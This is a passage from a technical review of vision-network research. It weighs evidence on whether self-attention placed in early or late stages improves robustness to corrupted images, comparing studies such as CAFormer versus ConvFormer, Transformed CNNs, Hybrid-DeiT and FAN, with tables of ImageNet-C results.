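In the closest comparison available, attention in the late stages lowered mCE by a few points. Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, trained two networks that nearly match CoAtNet's layouts. ConvFormer uses convolution in all four stages, and CAFormer uses self-attention in the last two. CAFormer had the lower mCE at all four model sizes, by 2.4 to 4.3 points on 224-pixel images. Two studies from 2021 also added attention late, but one has no control result on corrupted images and the other reports no ImageNet-C result for its hybrid.

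### ConvFormer and CAFormer

Both networks repeat the same block, which Yu and colleagues call a MetaFormer block. It has two steps, each with a residual connection:

$$X' = X + \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}_1(X))$$

$$X'' = X' + \sigma(\text{Norm}_2(X')\,W_1)\,W_2$$

Here $X$ holds the numbers at every grid position, the two Norm functions rescale them, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The first step moves information between positions. The second step works on each position separately, using learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The layouts of ConvFormer and CAFormer differ only in the token mixers of stages 3 and 4. CAFormer uses attention in those stages, which gives it CoAtNet's C-C-T-T layout, while ConvFormer uses convolution throughout (C-C-C-C).

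ConvFormer's token mixer doubles the number of channels, applies a 7×7 depthwise convolution and then reduces the number of channels again. It has no squeeze-and-excitation unit, so it avoids one problem with CoAtNet's layouts, whose convolution blocks already contained some image-dependent weighting.

Replacing the convolutional mixer with self-attention hardly changes the size of the network. With $C$ channels, the convolutional mixer has $4C^2$ weights for mixing channels and $98C$ for the 7×7 filters. Self-attention has $4C^2$ weights, in four $C \times C$ matrices for the queries, keys, values and output. In stage 3 of the smallest model, which has 320 channels, the convolutional mixer has 440,960 weights and self-attention has 409,600.

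A 7×7 window is also large relative to the grids in these stages. It covers a quarter of stage 3's 14×14 grid and, when centered, all of stage 4's 7×7 grid, so a few such layers can carry information across the whole image. Attention does this in one layer, but the bigger difference is probably that its weights depend on the image.

The number in each model's name is its number of blocks. S18 has 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks in its four stages. S36, M36 and B36 have 3, 12, 18 and 3, and differ from one another in their numbers of channels. These are the results after training on ImageNet alone and testing at 224 pixels, with ConvFormer first in each cell:

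| Size | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) | CAFormer's advantage in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | 27 / 26 | 83.0 / 83.6 | 51.7 / 47.4 | 4.3 |
| S36 | 40 / 39 | 84.1 / 84.5 | 47.1 / 44.7 | 2.4 |
| M36 | 57 / 56 | 84.5 / 85.2 | 46.5 / 42.6 | 3.9 |
| B36 | 100 / 99 | 84.8 / 85.5 | 46.3 / 42.6 | 3.7 |

Clean error falls from 17.0% for ConvFormer-S18 to 16.4% for CAFormer-S18, a relative reduction of about 3.5%, while mCE falls from 51.7 to 47.4, or about 8.3%. DeiT-S has an mCE of 54.6 and a plain corruption error of 42.8%, so one point of mCE corresponds to roughly 0.8 points of plain error. At that ratio, CAFormer-S18 classifies about 3.4 more corrupted images correctly in every 100, but only 0.6 more clean ones.

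The larger pairs show the same pattern, with relative reductions of 2.5 to 4.6% in clean error and 5.1 to 8.4% in mCE. But this alone doesn't prove that attention helps with corruption specifically. Among DeiT's sizes, which all use the same operators, mCE also falls by two to three points for each point gained in clean accuracy. Showing a specific benefit would require CAFormer to have a lower mCE than a ConvFormer with the same clean accuracy.

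In the table, CAFormer-S36 and ConvFormer-M36 both have a clean accuracy of 84.5%, but CAFormer-S36 has the lower mCE, at 44.7 against 46.5. ConvFormer-M36 has 57 million parameters against 39 million and uses about 60% more computation. CAFormer-S36 also has a lower mCE than ConvFormer-B36, which has 100 million parameters, slightly higher clean accuracy and an mCE of 46.3, so neither size nor clean accuracy can explain CAFormer-S36's lower mCE.

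For the other sizes, straight lines between ConvFormer's results give an estimate like the earlier one for ConViT:

| | Clean accuracy (%) | CAFormer's mCE | Estimated mCE of a ConvFormer with that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | 83.6 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| S36 | 84.5 | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| M36 | 85.2 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| B36 | 85.5 | 42.6 | 45.8 |

CAFormer is 1.8 points better than the estimate in the first two rows and more than 3 points better in the last two. The last two differences are less reliable because no ConvFormer reached those accuracies, so the line is extrapolated beyond the data. Still, all four differences are much larger than ConViT's, which were 0.4 points or less. For S18, clean accuracy accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.3 points, leaving 1.8.

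### Larger training sets and larger images

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pre-training on ImageNet-21K. They also fine-tuned every network for 30 epochs on 384-pixel images. The table gives the mCE of ConvFormer and then CAFormer:

| Training data and image size | S18 | S36 | M36 | B36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 51.7 / 47.4 | 47.1 / 44.7 | 46.5 / 42.6 | 46.3 / 42.6 |
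| ImageNet, 384 pixels | 51.0 / 46.1 | 47.7 / 42.7 | 48.4 / 41.7 | 48.1 / 42.8 |
| ImageNet-21K, 224 pixels | 47.5 / 44.8 | 41.0 / 38.5 | 38.4 / 35.2 | 35.0 / 31.8 |
| ImageNet-21K, 384 pixels | 47.2 / 43.3 | 41.3 / 36.8 | 39.0 / 33.9 | 35.8 / 30.8 |

CAFormer has lower corruption error in all sixteen comparisons. These cover eight separately trained pairs of networks, each at two image sizes. The sixteen results aren't independent, because the versions of a network at the two sizes share their earlier training.

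With pre-training, the gap at 224 pixels is 2.5 to 3.2 points, and more of it is due to clean accuracy than with training on ImageNet alone. The same straight-line estimate puts CAFormer 1.2, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 points ahead of an equally accurate ConvFormer, from S18 to B36. These estimates are more reliable than the ones for ImageNet alone, because only B36 requires extending the line. Late attention therefore seems to lower mCE by one to two points beyond its effect on clean accuracy, and possibly by more in large networks trained on ImageNet alone.

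At 384 pixels, the gap grows to 4.9–6.7 points with ImageNet training and 3.9–5.1 points with ImageNet-21K. Every network becomes more accurate on clean images, but ConvFormer's mCE worsens in six of eight cases, while CAFormer's improves in seven of eight. Two other networks in the study, both trained on ImageNet alone, show the same pattern. The mCE of Swin-B, which uses windowed attention, improves from 54.4 to 49.4, while that of ConvNeXt-B, which is purely convolutional, worsens from 46.8 to 48.6.

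Part of the reason may be that the convolution window stays at 7×7 while the grid grows. In stage 3 the grid becomes 24×24, so the window covers 8.5% of it instead of 25%, while attention still covers all of it. The test also changes, because ImageNet-C's standard images are 224 pixels wide and a network that takes 384-pixel inputs presumably gets enlarged copies, with coarser noise and wider blur than in the standard benchmark. The 224-pixel results are therefore safer to rely on.

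### Remaining differences between ConvFormer and CAFormer

Yu and colleagues trained ConvFormer and CAFormer with the same number of epochs, batch size and data augmentation, but with different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They used AdamW for ConvFormer. CAFormer lost a little accuracy with AdamW at their large batch size, so they trained it with LAMB, which handles large batches better, and doubled the learning rate. When training on ImageNet alone, they also added dropout, which randomly switches off part of a layer during training, to the classifier head of the three larger CAFormers. The ConvFormers had no dropout in the head until fine-tuning.

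Dropout is unlikely to be the main cause. The S18 networks were trained without dropout on ImageNet and had the largest gap at 224 pixels. With ImageNet-21K, the listed settings for the M36 pair differ only in the optimizer and its learning rates, and CAFormer still did better by 3.2 points.

It's harder to rule out the optimizer. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) switched a ResNet-50 from SGD, the traditional choice for convolutional networks, to AdamW. Its corruption error rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, and its clean accuracy dropped by a point. The rise in corruption error is equivalent to about 3 points on the mCE scale, with no change in architecture. AdamW and LAMB are much more alike than AdamW and SGD, so I expect a smaller effect here. Testing this would require a ConvFormer trained with LAMB, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

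Yu and colleagues also report a single number for each network, with no repeated runs. As an indication of how much such numbers vary, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports a corruption error of 41.7 ± 0.6 for one convolutional network, or about ± 0.8 on the mCE scale. Even the smallest gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer is three times that, and all eight separately trained pairs favor CAFormer, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

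The bigger limitation is that CAFormer has only one layout. Attention on the large grids of stages 1 and 2 would have taken too much compute, so Yu and colleagues didn't build a version with early attention. CAFormer's attention is also only loosely "late", since it takes up 12 of the 18 blocks in S18 and 21 of the 36 in the larger models. No version has attention in stage 4 alone, so the three blocks there might produce most of the gain or almost none of it.

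The comparison also doesn't show which property of attention matters. Yu and colleagues built two other networks that could help answer this. IdentityFormer has no token mixer, so positions mix only through downsampling. RandFormer adds a fixed random matrix in stages 3 and 4, which blends all positions in the same way for every image. This raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points, depending on model size. A ConvFormer with fixed global mixing in its last two stages would separate the benefit of mixing across the whole image from the benefit of weights that adapt to each image. But Yu and colleagues report only clean accuracy for RandFormer, which isn't enough to infer its robustness.

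### Turning trained convolutions into attention

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021), in *Transformed CNNs*, started from convolutional networks that had already finished training. They rewrote some of the convolutions as GPSA layers, the gated attention layers from ConViT, and trained the result a little longer.

The rewriting relies on a proof by Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, that an attention layer with enough heads can express any convolution. As in ConViT, nine heads can stand in for the nine positions of a 3×3 filter. The trained convolution has one matrix for each position, and the matrix for neighbor $h$ is $W^h_{\text{filter}}$. The attention layer computes

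$$Y = \sum_{h=1}^{9} A^h X\, W_{\text{val}}\, W^h_{\text{out}}$$

where $A^h$ contains the attention weights of head $h$. d'Ascoli and colleagues set $W_{\text{val}}$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and $W^h_{\text{out}}$ to $W^h_{\text{filter}}$. If head $h$ puts all its attention on neighbor $h$, then $A^h X$ simply picks out that neighbor's values, and the sum is exactly the output of the old convolution. ConViT's layers start out like convolutions with random filters, whereas these start with filters that already work.

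In practice the copy is only approximate, because d'Ascoli and colleagues kept ConViT's soft starting gate and set $\alpha = 1$. With these values, only about 23% of a head's attention reliably goes to the neighbor it is supposed to copy. Fine-tuning therefore has to correct the copy's errors as well as improve on the original.

They converted only the 3×3 convolutions in the last stage, because full attention on larger grids takes too much computation. They also removed the downsampling step at the start of that stage, so with 224-pixel images it works on a 14×14 grid instead of 7×7. These changes raise computation for the smallest converted network from 4.6 to 17.6 billion operations per image. The larger input roughly doubles the computation, and the conversion roughly doubles it again.

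The starting networks were ResNet-RS models, which are ResNets with an updated design and training recipe. Fine-tuning took 50 epochs, with AdamW, DeiT's augmentation and larger images than in the original training. The scores below are corruption accuracy, so higher is better:

| Original network | Clean accuracy, original (%) | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned without attention (%) | Clean accuracy, transformed (%) | Corruption accuracy, original (%) | Corruption accuracy, transformed (%) |
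|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-RS | 78.8 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| ResNet101-RS | 80.3 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 44.1 | 52.9 |
| ResNet152-RS | 81.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 49.9 | 54.5 |
| ResNet200-RS | 82.8 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| ResNet270-RS | 83.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| ResNet350-RS | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 53.9 | 59.2 |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises by 4.6 to 11.2 points, far more than accuracy on clean images. The transformed ResNet101-RS is even more accurate than the original ResNet200-RS on corrupted images (52.9% versus 49.3%), although it is slightly less accurate on clean ones. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that self-attention improves robustness more than it improves classification accuracy.

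That conclusion requires corruption results for the original networks fine-tuned without attention, but the paper reports only their clean accuracy. On clean images, most of ResNet50-RS's gain comes from higher test resolution and fine-tuning. Testing the original at 224 pixels instead of 160 raises its accuracy from 78.8% to 79.9%, fine-tuning without attention brings it to 80.4%, and attention adds the last 0.6 points. The paper gives no such breakdown for the 11.2-point gain on ImageNet-C.

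The transformed ResNet270-RS gained 5.0 points on corrupted images, but this gain may have come from the new training recipe, even though fine-tuning alone raised the original network's clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. A recipe can improve corruption accuracy without improving clean accuracy, as AugMix did. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, adding RandAugment and Mixup, both part of DeiT's augmentation, cut a ResNet-50's corruption error by 4.6 points and lowered its clean accuracy.

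ResNet50-RS was also unusually easy to improve. d'Ascoli and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 46.1% corruption accuracy, a figure they took from Bhojanapalli and colleagues. This is more than nine points above ResNet50-RS and only 1.9 below the transformed network. The two groups may have trained and tested their networks differently, but the comparison makes it hard to credit attention with the whole 11.2-point gain.

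The gain for the transformed ResNet50-RS grows almost linearly with corruption severity and is largest for low contrast, bad weather and blur. d'Ascoli and colleagues hypothesize that attention helps the network separate an object from its background, and their attention maps show the object's outline more clearly in later layers. The augmentation could produce a similar pattern, since RandAugment overlaps with some of ImageNet-C's corruptions. The missing control would also have helped test this.

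In the transformed ResNet270-RS, the first of the four converted attention layers stayed mostly convolutional, but most heads in the other three did at least come to depend on content. In ConViT, too, the later layers were the first to stop relying on position.

Even so, the transformed networks are less robust than DeiT for their size. DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, has a corruption accuracy of 55.4% in the same table, while the transformed ResNet152-RS has four times as many parameters and reaches 54.5%. The largest transformed network, with 167 million parameters, reaches 59.2%, against 60.7% for DeiT-B with 87 million. That network has a higher clean accuracy than DeiT-B, 84.5% against 82.0%, so clean accuracy doesn't explain its lower corruption accuracy.

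d'Ascoli and colleagues also ran an experiment that would have made a much better test. They trained a ResNet-50 and a hybrid version of it from scratch for 400 epochs in the same setting. The hybrid reached 79.95% on clean images and the ResNet-50 reached 79.04%. An ImageNet-C score for these two networks would have come close to isolating attention in the last stage, but they report only clean accuracy.

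### Hybrid-DeiT

Bai and colleagues tested whether transformers are still more robust than convolutional networks when both get the same training. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which are similar in size, for 100 epochs each, and the two reached nearly identical clean accuracy. They label their ImageNet-C scores mCE, but the numbers appear to be plain average errors. For DeiT-S trained for the usual 300 epochs, they report 42.8, which is exactly 100 minus the 57.2% corruption accuracy that Tian and colleagues measured.

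| Network | Optimizer | Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | No strong augmentation | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD | RandAugment, Mixup | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | AdamW | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix | 76.8 | 48.0 |

The best recipe for ResNet-50 reduces the gap from 9.9 points to 4.3. Longer training didn't close it either. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S had a corruption error of 42.8%, while ResNet-101, which is twice as large and about equally accurate on clean images, had 45.8%.

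Bai and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S still had a corruption error of 54.2%. A DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 had 49.3%, well below its teacher's 55.6%. The robustness seems to come from the architecture, and they attribute it to DeiT's "self-attention-like" design. But DeiT differs from a ResNet in more than attention, and *Can CNNs Be More Robust than Transformers?* disputes that attention is the cause.

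Hybrid-DeiT was built to test this more directly. It feeds the output of a ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini, a small transformer, and the combination was trained with DeiT's recipe. The hybrid has about 21 million parameters, while ResNet-18 has 11.7 million and DeiT-Mini has 10.0 million, so it must contain nearly all of both. Its attention therefore comes very late, after an essentially complete convolutional network.

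Bai and colleagues say the hybrid was more robust than a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe, and less robust than DeiT-S. The numbers they give are gains of 1.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which removes local texture from images but keeps their overall shapes. They give no number for ImageNet-C. A copy of the page for their code, ecosyste.ms' *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, has scores for the hybrid's two halves but none for the hybrid. Adding the published gains to ResNet-50's scores gives this comparison:

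| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DeiT's recipe | 11.7 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 64.1 |
| DeiT-Mini | 10.0 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 54.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 25.6 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 25.6 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 52.3 |
| Hybrid-DeiT | about 21 | about 5.6 | about 10.7 | no figure |
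| DeiT-S | 22.1 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 48.0 |

The ResNet-50 with the better recipe does slightly better than the hybrid on both benchmarks without any attention. On ImageNet-A, the hybrid is also worse than DeiT-Mini alone. Putting a ResNet-18 in front of the transformer seems to have lowered accuracy there, perhaps because the convolutions discard detail that the transformer could have used. These results weakly support Bai and colleagues' claim that attention-like architecture is essential for robustness.

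The missing ImageNet-C score can't be reliably guessed from the other two benchmarks, because different kinds of robustness don't always improve together. CAFormer-S18 was 8.2 points more accurate than ConvFormer-S18 on ImageNet-A, but both scored 48.7% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery and other renditions.

### Late attention or simply more attention?

The three studies provide reasonable evidence that late attention is better than no attention, but nearly all of it comes from ConvFormer and CAFormer. All six transformed networks also became more robust, but an unknown share of their gain comes from fine-tuning. Hybrid-DeiT adds almost no evidence on common corruptions. The effect of late attention is also modest compared with that of training. RandAugment and Mixup improved ResNet-50 by the equivalent of about 6 points of mCE, more than CAFormer gained over ConvFormer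 at any size on 224-pixel images.

None of the three studies moved a fixed amount of attention from late stages to early ones, so they can't show that late is the best place for it. The comparisons with DeiT, which uses attention from its first block to its last, are mixed. DeiT is more robust than transformed networks of similar or larger size, and more robust than Hybrid-DeiT on the benchmarks with published numbers. But CAFormer-S18, with 26 million parameters and an mCE of 47.4, is more robust than DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters and an mCE of 54.6. Their recipes, grids and clean accuracy differ, so this doesn't settle whether early attention would make a hybrid more or less robust.

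## Does attention in the early stages help or hurt?

Early attention seems to make little difference to corruption error, though the evidence is limited. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the first part of an attention-based network with convolution, and mCE changed by less than one point at each of three model sizes. Other researchers compared attention with convolution in the early stages but measured only clean accuracy. I found no corruption result for a network with attention early and convolution late, though one may exist.

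### Why early attention is rare

Attention requires a lot of computation in the early stages. On a 56×56 grid, each layer of full attention compares about 9.8 million query-key pairs, 256 times the 38,416 pairs on a 14×14 grid. The computation for a convolution grows only with the number of positions, which is 16 times as large on the 56×56 grid.

Early stages usually have fewer channels, which offsets some of the extra computation. A ResNet's first stage has a quarter as many channels as its third, so comparing pairs of positions takes about 64 times as much computation there, rather than 256 times. But the network still computes 256 times as many attention weights. On the 56×56 grid, the weights of one head take up about 39 megabytes per image when stored as 32-bit numbers. In *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones*, Vaswani, Ramachandran and colleagues (2021)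 give the example of a 128×128 grid with 64 channels, where global attention takes about 28 times as much computation as a 3×3 convolution.

There are two common ways around this. One is to limit attention to a local area, as Vaswani and colleagues do in HaloNet. The network divides the grid into blocks, and each position attends to its own block and a border around it. With 8×8 blocks and a border of 3, each position on a 56×56 grid attends to 196 positions instead of 3,136, which cuts the number of pairs to about 0.6 million.

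Shen, Bello and colleagues (2020), in *Global Self-Attention Networks for Image Recognition*, kept attention global and changed the order of the multiplications. Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys first, which produces the huge table of pairs. Their global self-attention (GSA) module computes

$$Y = Q\,\big(\rho(K^\top)\,V\big)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and $\rho$ is a softmax over positions. The part in brackets summarizes the whole image in a small, fixed number of vectors, and each position then uses its query to combine them. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of positions. A second part of the module handles relative position, first along columns and then along rows, which takes about 350,000 pairs on a 56×56 grid.

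Both methods make early attention computationally feasible but change what the layer does. HaloNet's attention is local, and GSA's output is no longer a weighted average of values. Results for either might not apply to the full attention in DeiT or CAFormer.

### Replacing the early part of a transformer with convolution

Zhou and colleagues designed the fully attentional network, or FAN, to be robust to corruption. It keeps the self-attention of a transformer block and adds a form of attention over channels to the MLP, the part of the block that processes each position separately:

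$$\text{ECA}(Z) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\big(W_Q'\,\sigma(Z)\big)\,\sigma(\bar Z)^\top}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \odot \text{MLP}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ has one row for each channel and one column for each of the $n$ positions, and $\bar Z$ is the average of the rows. The softmax $\sigma$ runs over positions, and $W_Q'$ is a learned matrix. The fraction is one number per channel. It measures how well the channel's spatial pattern, after mixing by $W_Q'$, matches the average pattern. The sigmoid turns this number into a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the channel's MLP output.

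FAN-ViT uses FAN blocks throughout. FAN-Hybrid starts with two convolutional stages, each with three ConvNeXt blocks, and uses FAN blocks after that. Zhou and colleagues chose this layout because, in FAN, positions belonging to the same object form clusters mainly in the later blocks. They inferred that the early blocks extract local patterns, which convolution can also do.

They trained both versions on ImageNet alone for 300 epochs, with the same optimizer and DeiT's augmentation. FAN-ViT comes first in each cell:

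| Size | Parameters (millions) | Computation (billion operations) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 7 / 7 | 1.3 / 3.5 | 79.2 / 80.1 | 57.5 / 57.4 | no figure |
| S | 28 / 26 | 5.3 / 6.7 | 82.5 / 83.6 | 64.5 / 64.7 | 47.7 / 47.8 |
| B | 54 / 50 | 10.4 / 11.3 | 83.6 / 83.9 | 67.0 / 66.4 | 44.4 / 45.2 |
| L | 81 / 77 | 15.8 / 16.9 | 83.9 / 84.3 | 67.7 / 68.3 | 43.3 / 43.0 |

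FAN-Hybrid has a slightly worse mCE than FAN-ViT at sizes S and B and a slightly better one at size L. These gaps are too small to rank the two designs. Zhou and colleagues list FAN-B-Hybrid at 45.2, but *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023), which followed FAN's training settings, lists it at 46.1. That 0.9-point difference, for what should be the same network, is larger than any of the three gaps between the designs.

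Zhou and colleagues' best-known result, an mCE of 35.8, also comes from FAN-L-Hybrid, but that model was pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-22K dataset. They report no score for a FAN-ViT with the same pre-training, so we can't tell from this result whether early convolution helped.

The hybrid is more accurate on clean images at every size, by 0.3 to 1.1 points. (For size S, Zhou and colleagues report a gap of 0.6 points instead of 1.1 in another table.) Its mCE is no lower, though higher clean accuracy usually comes with a lower mCE. FAN-S-Hybrid has the same clean accuracy as FAN-B-ViT, 83.6%, but its mCE is 3.4 points higher. FAN-B-Hybrid matches FAN-L-ViT at 83.9%, but its mCE is 1.9 points higher.

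This could mean that early attention helps with corruption specifically, but in both pairs the FAN-ViT is also much larger, and size alone seems to matter in this family. From FAN-S-Hybrid to FAN-B-Hybrid, clean accuracy rises by only 0.3 points while mCE falls by 2.6.

### Better on noise, worse on pixelation

The near-tie in mCE hides larger differences between corruption types. Zhou and colleagues list accuracy for 16 types, 13 of which belong to the standard 15. The table gives the hybrid's accuracy minus FAN-ViT's, in percentage points:

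| Size | Noise (average of 4 types) | Pixelation | Frosted-glass blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | +1.1 | −8.8 | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| S | +3.3 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −3.4 |
| B | +1.4 | −4.8 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| L | +3.1 | −3.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

At all four sizes, the hybrid is better on all four kinds of noise and worse on pixelation, frosted glass and contrast. Results that consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each network was presumably trained only once. So early convolution seems to change robustness, but its effects on different corruptions largely cancel out in the average.

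One possible reason is that FAN-Hybrid starts with ConvNeXt's 4-pixel patches, while FAN-ViT starts with 16-pixel ones. The hybrid may therefore rely more on small details, which pixelation and frosted glass destroy. That wouldn't explain the hybrid's advantage on noise, which also damages small details. Zhou and colleagues don't test either effect. For someone choosing a network, the likely type of corruption may matter more than the mCE.

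### What FAN-Hybrid changes besides attention

Comparing FAN-Hybrid with FAN-ViT doesn't cleanly test early attention, because FAN-ViT never uses attention on a fine grid. FAN-ViT keeps ViT's layout, so with 224-pixel images all its blocks work on a 14×14 grid. FAN-Hybrid adds convolution on finer grids before the attention begins. At the three larger sizes it has 2 to 4 million fewer parameters than FAN-ViT despite the added convolution, so it presumably has fewer FAN blocks. It also takes more computation at every size, and 2.7 times as much at size T.

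FAN-ViT also contains convolution, because Zhou and colleagues added a depthwise convolution to the MLP of each block for their comparisons with other networks. The comparison is therefore between early blocks that combine attention with some convolution and early blocks that use only convolution.

The later blocks appear to matter much more than the early ones. ConvNeXt-T, a fully convolutional network about as large as FAN-S-Hybrid, has an mCE of 53.2 in one of Zhou and colleagues' tables and 54.8 in another. FAN-S-Hybrid has 47.8, which is at least 5.4 points better. Using FAN blocks in the early part as well changes mCE by only 0.1. At the largest size, ConvNeXt-B has 46.8, FAN-L-Hybrid 43.0 and FAN-L-ViT 43.3. The gap between ConvNeXt and the hybrids isn't due to self-attention alone, because FAN blocks also have channel attention and the training recipes may differ. Replacing a more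 conventional form of channel attention with the one in the formula above was enough on its own to lower FAN-ViT-S's mCE from 51.4 to 47.7.

DeiT's lead over Hybrid-DeiT and over transformed CNNs of similar size does not show that early attention helps, because those networks differ from DeiT in many other ways.

### Convolutional stems

A smaller change is to replace only the stem, the part of a network before its first block. ViT's stem cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and converts each one into a token in a single step. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) replaces this stem with a short stack of 3×3 convolutions, most of which halve the resolution, followed by one 1×1 convolution that outputs the same 14×14 grid. It also removes one transformer block to keep the computation about equal, so this comparison is better matched than FAN's.

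Across four model sizes, from smallest to largest, the convolutional stem improved clean accuracy by 3.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.4 points after 400 epochs on ImageNet. With pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the gains at the three larger sizes were 1.8, 1.3 and 0.9 points. A little convolution seems to be enough. Xiao and colleagues point out that an earlier hybrid ViT, with 40 convolutional layers before the transformer, was no better than the ordinary ViT.

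"Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better" calls the convolutional stem "more robust" in the sense that training is less sensitive to settings such as the optimizer and learning rate. In a 50-epoch test, switching from AdamW to SGD raised clean error by 5.3 points with the patch stem and by only 0.7 with the convolutional one. The paper tests the networks on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, but not on corrupted images.

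This sensitivity would also complicate a corruption test. If both stems were trained with the same recipe, the patch stem might do worse only because the recipe suited it less. A fair test would tune the training settings for each stem, as Xiao and colleagues did in their stability experiments.

The closest corruption evidence comes from convolutional networks and suggests the opposite. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* replaced the convolutional stem of several networks with ViT-style patches. With 16-pixel patches, scores improved by at least 1.2 points on every robustness benchmark and by 6.6 points on Stylized-ImageNet, although larger patches tended to lower clean accuracy. If ViTs behave the same way, a convolutional stem would improve clean accuracy but reduce corruption robustness. FAN-Hybrid's results partly fit this, since its clean accuracy rose but its mCE barely changed.

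Networks with convolutional stems have done better in adversarial tests. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that a ResNet-50 was more robust to attacks with a convolutional stem than with a stem that used 4-pixel patches, and attributes the difference to the convolutional stem's overlapping windows and more gradual downsampling. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that convolutional stems also made ViT and ConvNeXt more robust to attacks when the networks were trained on attacked images. But adversarial tests measure the worst case, so these results don't show how the stems would handle fog or JPEG compression.

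### Swapping attention and convolution stage by stage

Two studies varied how many stages use attention instead of convolution. Shen and colleagues worked backward from the last of ResNet-50's four residual groups, which correspond to stages, and replaced the 3×3 convolutions with GSA modules. They trained each version for 90 epochs on ImageNet. Vaswani and colleagues started from the other end, with HaloNet-H7, which uses local attention in all four stages, and replaced attention with convolution from the first stage onward. All their versions had about 67 million parameters. Both studies measured only clean accuracy:

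| Stages with attention | GSA version of ResNet-50 (%) | Time per image (ms) | HaloNet-H7 (%) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 22.6 | no figure | no figure |
| 4 | 77.7 | 23.2 | 83.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 78.5 | 24.5 | 84.7 | 1.0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 78.7 | 28.5 | 84.6 | 1.4 |
| All four | 78.5 | 31.7 | 84.9 | 1.9 |

Attention in stage 3 clearly helps, raising accuracy by 0.8 points in one study and 0.9 in the other. The effects in the two earlier stages are much smaller, and their direction differs between the studies. Adding attention to stage 2 raises accuracy by 0.2 points in the GSA network and lowers it by 0.1 in HaloNet. In stage 1, it lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in the GSA network and raises it by 0.3 in HaloNet.

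Shen and colleagues conclude that global attention helps everywhere except in the first few layers, which typically learn low-level features. Their table supports this only weakly. Xiao and colleagues treat differences of 0.1 to 0.2 points on ImageNet as noise, and neither of these studies reports repeated runs. The GSA network also slightly blurs the division between stages, because it reduces the grid only after the first attention module of each later group, so the first module in group 2 still works on the 56×56 grid.

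HaloNet's convolution stages contain squeeze-and-excitation units, which add some image-dependent weighting. Vaswani and colleagues left these units out in a second comparison, which used a different HaloNet with about 85 million parameters, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. On 384-pixel images, accuracy was 85.6% with attention in all stages and 85.5% with convolution in the first two. On 512-pixel images, both versions reached 85.8%. The version with early convolution processed images more than twice as fast.

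Attention in the first two stages adds little to clean accuracy and takes a lot of time. It could still have a larger effect on corruption error, since CAFormer's advantage over ConvFormer on corrupted images was greater than its clean accuracy would predict.

Existing networks with attention on a 56×56 grid aren't unusually robust. Swin-T, which uses windowed attention from its first stage, has an mCE of 59.6 according to Zhou and colleagues and about 62 in the two studies discussed earlier. CvT-13 has an mCE of 57.1. Both are worse than DeiT-S, at 54.6, which uses attention only on a 14×14 grid. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Swin's windows are the problem, because attention within a window has to go somewhere even when the window has no useful content. If so, the weakness comes from making attention local, which is the most common way to reduce the compute that early attention needs.

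### The missing experiment

Both stage-by-stage studies tested early attention only in networks that also had late attention. To find out what early attention does by itself, researchers would need to test four layouts, with C for convolution and T for attention:

| | Convolution in stages 3 and 4 | Attention in stages 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution in stages 1 and 2 | C-C-C-C | C-C-T-T |
| Attention in stages 1 and 2 | T-T-C-C | T-T-T-T |

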